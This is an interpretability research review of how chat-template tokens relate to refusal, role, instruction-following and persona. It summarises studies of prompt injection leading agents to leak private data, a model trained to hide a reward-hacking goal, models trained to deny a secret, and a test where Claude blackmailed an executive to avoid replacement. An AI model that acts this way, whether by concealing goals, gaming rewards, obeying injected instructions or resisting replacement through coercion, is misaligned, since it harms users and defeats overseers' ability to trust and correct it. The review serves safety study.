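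Budathoki and colleagues also compared each student's refusal direction before and after distillation. The cosine similarity was between 0.53 and 0.75 for students distilled with the chat template, and at least 0.97 for those distilled without it. They suggest that repeated training on harmless chats weakens the associations between role markers and refusal. But they used chat-formatted prompts for every measurement, and training on chat-formatted text would probably affect how a model processes those prompts most. Measuring the direction on plain requests as well would show whether the change is specific to the template.

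### Deciding or passing on a decision

All information about a request comes from the user's words, so the template tokens can't be its source. They could still be where the model turns a judgement about harm into a choice to refuse. There are three simple possibilities, and they predict different things about requests where harmfulness and outcome come apart:

| Where the model settles the outcome | End of the user's message reflects | Positions 11 to 14 reflect |
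|---|---|---|
| In the user's words, with the template passing it on | Outcome | Outcome |
| At the earlier template tokens | Harmfulness | Outcome |
| At the last position only | Harmfulness | Harmfulness |

Zhao and colleagues found that vectors group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction, which counts against the first row. They found no such grouping at neighbouring positions, which counts against the third. The second row therefore fits best, and it also fits the result that swapping single vectors at earlier template tokens can push a harmless request towards refusal.

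The evidence that refusal is decided at the template tokens is moderate at best. Grouping vectors by nearest cluster detects the largest differences between them, so it could miss a smaller signal about the outcome in the user's words. The patching experiments used ordinary harmful and harmless requests, for which a harm signal and a refusal signal predict the same result. The jailbreak measurements don't separate the two signals either. When a jailbreak succeeds and the harmful rate at the template stays low, the model may have failed to recognise the harm, or recognised it without acting on it.

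A cleaner experiment would use two similar harmless requests, one that the model accepts and one that it needlessly refuses, and swap only their vectors at positions 11 to 14. Since both requests are harmless, a difference in harmfulness couldn't explain the result. If the model then refused the first request and accepted the second, those positions would encode whether the model refuses.

Where refusal is decided may also vary between models, even those trained in the same way. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave two 1-billion-parameter models from the same pretraining run the same safety training in a different order. The two failed on nearly the same jailbreaks (a correlation of 0.98). For models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.81. The study measured behaviour, so it doesn't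 show that the location of refusal differs between models, but the lower correlation is a reason not to generalise from one checkpoint per model family.

### What a dictionary without these positions would miss

A dictionary trained without the post-instruction template tokens would probably still capture harm recognition, as long as its training text contained harmful requests. The model represents harm in both the user's words and the reply, and the crosscoder latent for harmful requests was active mostly outside the template.

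An analysis that excludes the template tokens would be more likely to miss the refusal decision, at least before the reply begins, because the refusal latent in the dictionary trained on real conversations was active mainly at those tokens.

Chua and colleagues also computed a refusal direction from the first 32 tokens of replies, and in the late layers it stayed aligned with the direction computed at the template tokens. A dictionary trained on replies that include refusals could therefore learn a similar direction, even if template tokens were excluded from training. Researchers could try that dictionary on template tokens, but they would need to check how well it reconstructs the vectors there.

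The effect also depends on which tokens the filter drops. Dropping only the BOS token removes neither signal. A filter that also drops the end-of-turn marker removes position 11, where *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses the refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B. A filter that drops every control token would keep only "assistant" and the final line breaks from the tokens after the user's message. A dictionary trained on the remaining tokens could still have a latent for refusal at position 15, just before the model acts on it, but lack the latents that show how the signal got there.

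Circuit diagrams that leave out the template tokens would have the same gap. The patching results indicate that the last position gets its information mainly from those tokens, which come just before it. If so, such a diagram would show a latent for harm at the user's words and a refusal at the end, but not the main connection between them.

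## Whether role and persona are stored at the template tokens

A model settles most refusals in the first few words of a reply, but it has to keep its role and character until the reply ends. A model told to answer as a pirate, for example, must keep track of whose turn it is, which instructions apply, and that the assistant talks like a pirate.

If the template tokens store a state such as role, instructions or character, it should be readable from their vectors, and changing those vectors should change the model's behaviour. If the same information is also present at ordinary words, the template is at most one of several places that hold it. Role comes closest to being stored at the template, while the evidence for instructions and character is much weaker.

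### Whose turn it is

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) presented the same neutral description to 25 open-weight chat models as an assistant message, a user message and a system message. Only the template around the text differed, so any difference in the vectors at the text's own tokens had to come from the template.

At each layer they measured the distances between the three versions. If D with two letters is the distance between two versions (A for assistant, U for user, S for system), the score for the assistant version is

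R(A) = D(US) / ((D(AU) + D(AS)) / 2)

Suppose the user and system versions are 2 apart and the assistant version is 8 from each. Then R(A) is 2/8 = 0.25, while the user version's score is 8/5 = 1.6, where 5 is its average distance from the other two. A layer counts as marking the model's own messages if the assistant version has the lowest score in at least 80% of 75 held-out texts. Thirteen of the 25 models had such layers beyond the first third of their depth. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, all 64 layers qualified at the tokens of the message itself.

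The difference between roles starts in the template and spreads quickly to the message text. Qwen's learned vectors for the words "assistant", "user" and "system" are almost equally far apart, with a score of 0.98. After one layer, the score on the message text is already 0.26, and only attention can have carried the difference there.

Besides the role words, Qwen can use another cue, the empty reasoning block that its template puts into the assistant's earlier messages. When Li and colleagues left this block out and ran the model without written reasoning, only 9 layers still marked its messages as its own, all in the first fifth of the network. The probability that it answered "you" (meaning itself) when asked who had written the message fell from 0.79 to 0.10. With reasoning switched on, it still recognised 63% of its own messages without the block. So when Qwen runs without written reasoning,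 it seems to recognise its messages largely from formatting that looks meaningless.

They also edited the mark. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the model's own message differed most from the same text as a user message, then swapped the values along those directions. They tested seven configurations, each a model with reasoning on or off. Giving the model's own message the user version's values cut the rate of "you" to at most 0.07 in every configuration. The reverse edit raised the rate of "you" for the user's message in every configuration, by 9% to 126% of the original gap. Swapping values along random directions had little effect.

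In Qwen3.8-27B and OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models, repeating the edits at one group of positions at a time showed that they worked mainly at the template tokens that close the message. These models therefore read the mark mostly from the closing tokens, even though it is present throughout the text. A dictionary trained only on ordinary words in chats could have a latent for the mark, but a circuit diagram built from that dictionary would omit the main connection to the answer.

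Two models had the mark only at the last token of the prompt. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B had it there at every layer, and Gemma-4-31B had it at 40 of 60 layers when the message answered an earlier request. The last token has to reflect the model's answer in the final layer, but that doesn't explain the mark in earlier layers. Researchers who skipped this token would wrongly conclude that the DeepSeek model doesn't distinguish its own messages from others.

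### Role tags and writing style

In real conversations, the role tags usually match the writing style, because users ask questions and the assistant answers them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, separated the two by wrapping the same passages of web text in the tags for each of five roles: system, user, the model's reasoning, its reply and tool output. They trained a linear classifier to identify the role from a token's activation. Because the text was the same in every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags.

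They then applied the classifier to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about gardening. The table shows the average probability it gave to "reasoning" across the model's reasoning tokens.

| Tags in the conversation | Probability of "reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| One pair of user tags around everything | 85% |

When user tags enclosed all the text, the classifier gave the reasoning text only a 2% probability of being the user's. Results for other roles were similar. In three models, text written in a user's style but placed inside tool tags still scored 79% to 88% for "user". Style seems to produce the same signal as the tags, and to override the tags when the two disagree.

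This looks inconsistent with the self-recognition study, which also tested gpt-oss-20b and found that the template changed the model's answers. The difference probably comes from the texts. Li and colleagues used descriptions with no first or second person, so the template was the only cue to who had written them. Ye and colleagues used text with a strong style. A model could rely on the tags when the style is neutral and mostly ignore them when it is strong.

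Ye and colleagues computed the role classifiers' probabilities at every token except the role tags. They concluded that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", but their measurements support a narrower claim about the vectors at the words. The model could still represent the correct role at the closing tag, where the gpt-oss models mainly read authorship in the editing experiment. Applying a classifier to the tags would test this, but the classifier would first need training at those positions.

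*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) has the same limitation. It trains similar classifiers on newer Qwen and Gemma models and applies them at up to 16 positions inside untrusted text. In exploratory tests related to detecting prompt injections (outside text disguised as an instruction), scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Role tags can affect a model's behaviour even if style influences the vectors at the words more than the tags do. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) puts the same mistake, such as "5 × 16 = 96", under different role labels and finds that the label affects whether models point it out. Because the experiment changes the whole input, it can't show which token positions carry the effect.

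### Which instructions apply

An instruction hidden in a web page should have no authority over a model that is only summarising the page. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get agents to leak private data using such instructions. The success rate rose from 2% when the classifiers showed the least role confusion to 70% when they showed the most. This confusion can be measured before the model writes anything, so a monitor could use it to stop a reply. But the classifiers detect it at ordinary words, so an analysis that left out the template tokens would still have found it.

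The self-recognition study uses a game to test more directly whether role determines which instruction a model follows. The system message describes a number-guessing game in which the player who sets the number replies "Go ahead" and the other player replies with a guess. In a later message, one player announces that they are the setter, so the model should reply "Go ahead" if it wrote that message and guess a number if the user did.

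Li and colleagues changed the model's own message so that its values along the role directions matched the user's. With one version of the rules, gpt-oss-120b went from acting as the setter in every game to never doing so. In gpt-oss-20b, the share of games in which the model acted as the setter fell by 53 and 36 percentage points under the two versions of the rules, and the reverse edit raised it by 56 and 72 points. The first edit did not change the behaviour of Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, and the reverse edit raised its share by only 5 and 25 points.

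The role mark can therefore determine which instruction a model acts on, at least in some models. These edits covered the message, its closing tokens and the next message, so they don't show how much the closing tokens contributed in the game.

There is less evidence about where the model stores the content of an instruction, and the question remains largely open. The crosscoder latent for requests for detail in Gemma 2 2B was active almost entirely at template tokens, which suggests that the model gathers at least one kind of instruction there. But the steering tests on that model used other latents, so it isn't clear whether the detail latent affects the reply. None of these experiments looked for a signal, before the reply begins, of whether the model will satisfy a particular constraint such as a word limit.

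### Persona directions from reply tokens

Most work on persona reads activations from the reply. The usual method comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025). According to *Steering at the Source* (2026), the method uses five pairs of system prompts for each trait, with one prompt in each pair to bring out the trait and the other to suppress it. Combining these prompts with 20 questions gives 200 samples. Like the refusal direction, the trait's direction is a difference between two averages, but each average covers all the tokens of the replies.

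*SYNC* (2026) uses the same averaging, on the grounds that the whole response, rather than any single token, carries a persona. This explains the choice of method but isn't evidence that the model works that way. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) instead reads activations at fixed template positions between the user's message and the reply, and notes that the best position can change with the template.

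Comparing the two choices on the same traits would help show where persona information is clearest. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes directions from the prompt average, the reply average and the last prompt token, but its experiments use only the reply average.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied the reply-averaging method to 275 characters, from reviewers and consultants to ghosts and bards. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions under five system prompts for each character. A judge model removed the replies that didn't fit the character. They then averaged activations from a middle layer over all tokens of the remaining replies.

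The Assistant Axis is the average for the model's default behaviour minus the average for the characters. It lies close to the main direction along which the characters differ, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models. Steering the models away from the assistant end at every token position made them more willing to take on other identities. Stronger steering often made them mystical or theatrical.

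These results are evidence against storage only at the template tokens, because both the direction and its effect can be found without measuring any of them. Lu and colleagues also ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on the chat model's replies and found main directions nearly identical to the chat model's. Much of the model's representation of character therefore seems to come from pretraining, before chat training teaches it the template. The misaligned-persona latent that OpenAI found with a dictionary trained on web text also supports this.

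*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracts persona directions from descriptions, dialogues and narration. On the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, directions from narration averaged 18.5 on the paper's measure of steering effectiveness, compared with 18.4 for descriptions and 12.2 for dialogues. The variation was larger than these averages. Directions from different kinds of text had cosine similarities below 0.5, so a direction recovered from a story may capture only part of what the model uses in a chat.

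A pirate's reply contains different words from an ordinary assistant's, so its average activation would differ even if the model only recognised the style of the text so far. The steering results show that the persona directions read from replies also influence what the model writes next. But the averages can't show whether the persona information in the reply tokens came from the template tokens, the system message or the words already written.

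In one example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a persona starts at ordinary words. The system prompt tells Claude 3.5 Haiku that it is a preschool student, and the model replies that it doesn't know the square root of 27. The attribution graph leads from features for preschool children to features for playing a child, and then to "I don't know". Steering with one of these features at every position made the model give its age as five. Anthropic presents the study as preliminary, and because the steering covered every position, it doesn't show whether the template tokens play a part.

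### Emotion features before the reply

The best evidence that the template reflects the assistant's character comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. They computed a direction for each emotion by averaging the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards and subtracting the average over all emotions. These directions came from ordinary words, but the researchers could measure them at any token, including those in the template.

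Their chat format puts "Human:" and "Assistant:" before the messages. The colon after "Assistant" is the last token before the reply, so it corresponds to the final line breaks in the Llama example.

They wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's. In one, the user has just put an entire retirement account into a new cryptocurrency. Emotion scores at the full stop near the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with scores at the colon. Scores at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with the average score over the first 20 tokens of the model's reply, compared with 0.59 for scores at the full stop.

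The colon before the reply clearly contains information about the reply's tone. But comparing it with the full stop overstates how special it is, because at the full stop the model hasn't yet read the question that ends each prompt, "What do you think?" The final question mark would have been a fairer comparison and might have predicted the tone nearly as well. The colon is also the last position before the reply, so it would show some correlation with the tone no matter where the model worked it out.

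Another test changed only the dose of a painkiller the user had taken, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. In the later layers, the "terrified" direction was already stronger for the dangerous dose at the user's words, and the difference was largest at the template tokens before the reply. The model evidently represents the danger before it reaches the template, and represents it more strongly there.

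Sofroniew and colleagues also used the colon to compare the base model with the final chat model. Chat training strengthened directions such as "brooding" and "reflective" and weakened ones such as "playful" and "enthusiastic". The changes were very similar for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts (correlation 0.90). The colon is useful for this comparison because both models have processed the same text up to that point, whereas their replies would differ. Unfamiliar markers, which complicated the crosscoder results, should also be less of a problem here, since "Human:" and "Assistant:" are ordinary words.

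The causal evidence mostly comes from other positions. In a test where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, an early version did so 22% of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" direction raised the rate to 72%, and strengthening "calm" reduced it to zero. The researchers steered throughout the test, so these effects can't be attributed to the colon. Prompts that led to more blackmail also had higher "desperate" scores at the colon, but there were only six prompts, and the same pattern appeared elsewhere in the prompt and in the replies.

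They did steer at selected positions in a preference experiment that asked the model to choose between two activities. Adding the "blissful" direction only at the words for certain activities raised those activities' average Elo rating (the scale used in chess) by 212 points, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. Steering at ordinary words in the user's message is therefore enough to change what the model chooses.

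The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state that could be read at every token, even when the emotion was unrelated to the current text. A classifier trained for this did well on held-out examples of its training scenarios, but the passages it responded to in natural documents showed little recognisable emotion. The directions they found distinguished the current speaker from the other speaker, and worked much the same way with invented names in place of "Human" and "Assistant". They suggest that the model could keep a lasting state in the keys and values of earlier tokens and retrieve it through attention when needed. Some of those tokens could belong to the template, but the experiment doesn't identify them.

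### The hidden-objective audit

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues built a test for methods of finding hidden goals. They trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score replies during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. The supposed flaws included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to numbers with needless decimal places. Four teams then investigated the trained model.

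Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. Following the original audit, they examined SAE latents at the assistant token. They summed each latent's activation there over all the prompts in one of their training datasets, then inspected the 20 latents with the highest totals.

One of the 20 latents was active in replies wherever the model exploited a flaw, such as when it added decimals or recommended a film for no good reason. It was also active on the invented documents used to teach the model about these flaws. But in the original Llama model, the same latent responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, with some activity on text about AI. An auditor who saw only that description might well have dismissed it. Sheshadri and colleagues say they are unsure whether finding the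 latent would have exposed the hidden goal.

Ranking latents at the assistant token produced a short list without requiring any knowledge of what the model was hiding. The latent could also be seen in replies, but an average over reply tokens might have missed it. A latent active at 5 of 300 reply tokens has an average only one sixtieth of its strength at those 5. The paper doesn't report the same ranking for other positions, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the assistant token was necessary.

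A study in the Transformer Circuits Thread provides a possible reason to look at the template tokens. In another model with this hidden goal, features for the reward-model flaws were active in any conversation between "Human" and "Assistant", whatever the topic. These features received input directly from features for the conversation format. Suppressing the flaw features reduced the probability that the model would add an unwanted rhyme after a poem from about 48% to 12%.

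The connection to the format suggests that training tied the goal to the assistant's role. But the flaw features were active throughout the conversation, not only at the template tokens. The model's separate habit of putting chocolate in recipes depended only weakly on these features.

### Starting a persona and storing it

Changing whose turn it is can sharply change a model's character. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret but deny knowing it. One of the most effective ways to reveal the secret was to supply the first few words of the user's next message and have the model write the rest. The user role header appears to have suppressed the denial, which training had tied to the assistant role.

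This doesn't always work. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their model to resist questioning, then had it write the user's turn too. It revealed almost nothing, because the training had made the concealment carry over to that turn.

Template tokens can start a persona, and the last one reflects the tone of the reply, but there is little evidence that they alone store the persona. Later tokens can recover it from the system message and the reply so far. The patching experiment on Gemma 2 2B is consistent with this, since the chat model's template vectors mattered much more near the start of a reply than over the whole reply.

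Swapping the vectors at the template tokens between a pirate prompt and an ordinary one would test the account more directly. A long reply should keep the swapped character to the end if the template stores the persona, but drift back to the character in the system message if the template only starts it.

The table shows how leaving out the template tokens would have affected the main findings. "Kept" means researchers could have obtained the result from other positions.

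| Finding | Positions used | Without the template tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A DeepSeek model marks its own messages (Li and colleagues) | Last prompt token | Lost |
| Some models read authorship mainly at the end of a message (Li and colleagues) | Closing template tokens | Lost |
| Chat training changes Claude's emotional tone before it replies (Sofroniew and colleagues) | Colon after "Assistant" | Partly lost, unless the user's words show the same change |
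| One latent is linked to a hidden objective (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Assistant token | Probably harder to find |
| Role confusion predicts successful prompt injection (Ye and colleagues) | Ordinary words | Kept |
| Steering along the Assistant Axis changes a model's willingness to adopt other identities (Lu and colleagues) | Reply tokens for the direction, all tokens for steering | Kept |
| Desperation increases blackmail (Sofroniew and colleagues) | Story tokens for the direction, the whole test for steering | Probably kept |

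Removing only the BOS token would have preserved every result in the table. Removing all control tokens would have kept the word "assistant" and the colon after it, but could have removed the end-of-turn marker, one of the tokens that close a message in Qwen's template.
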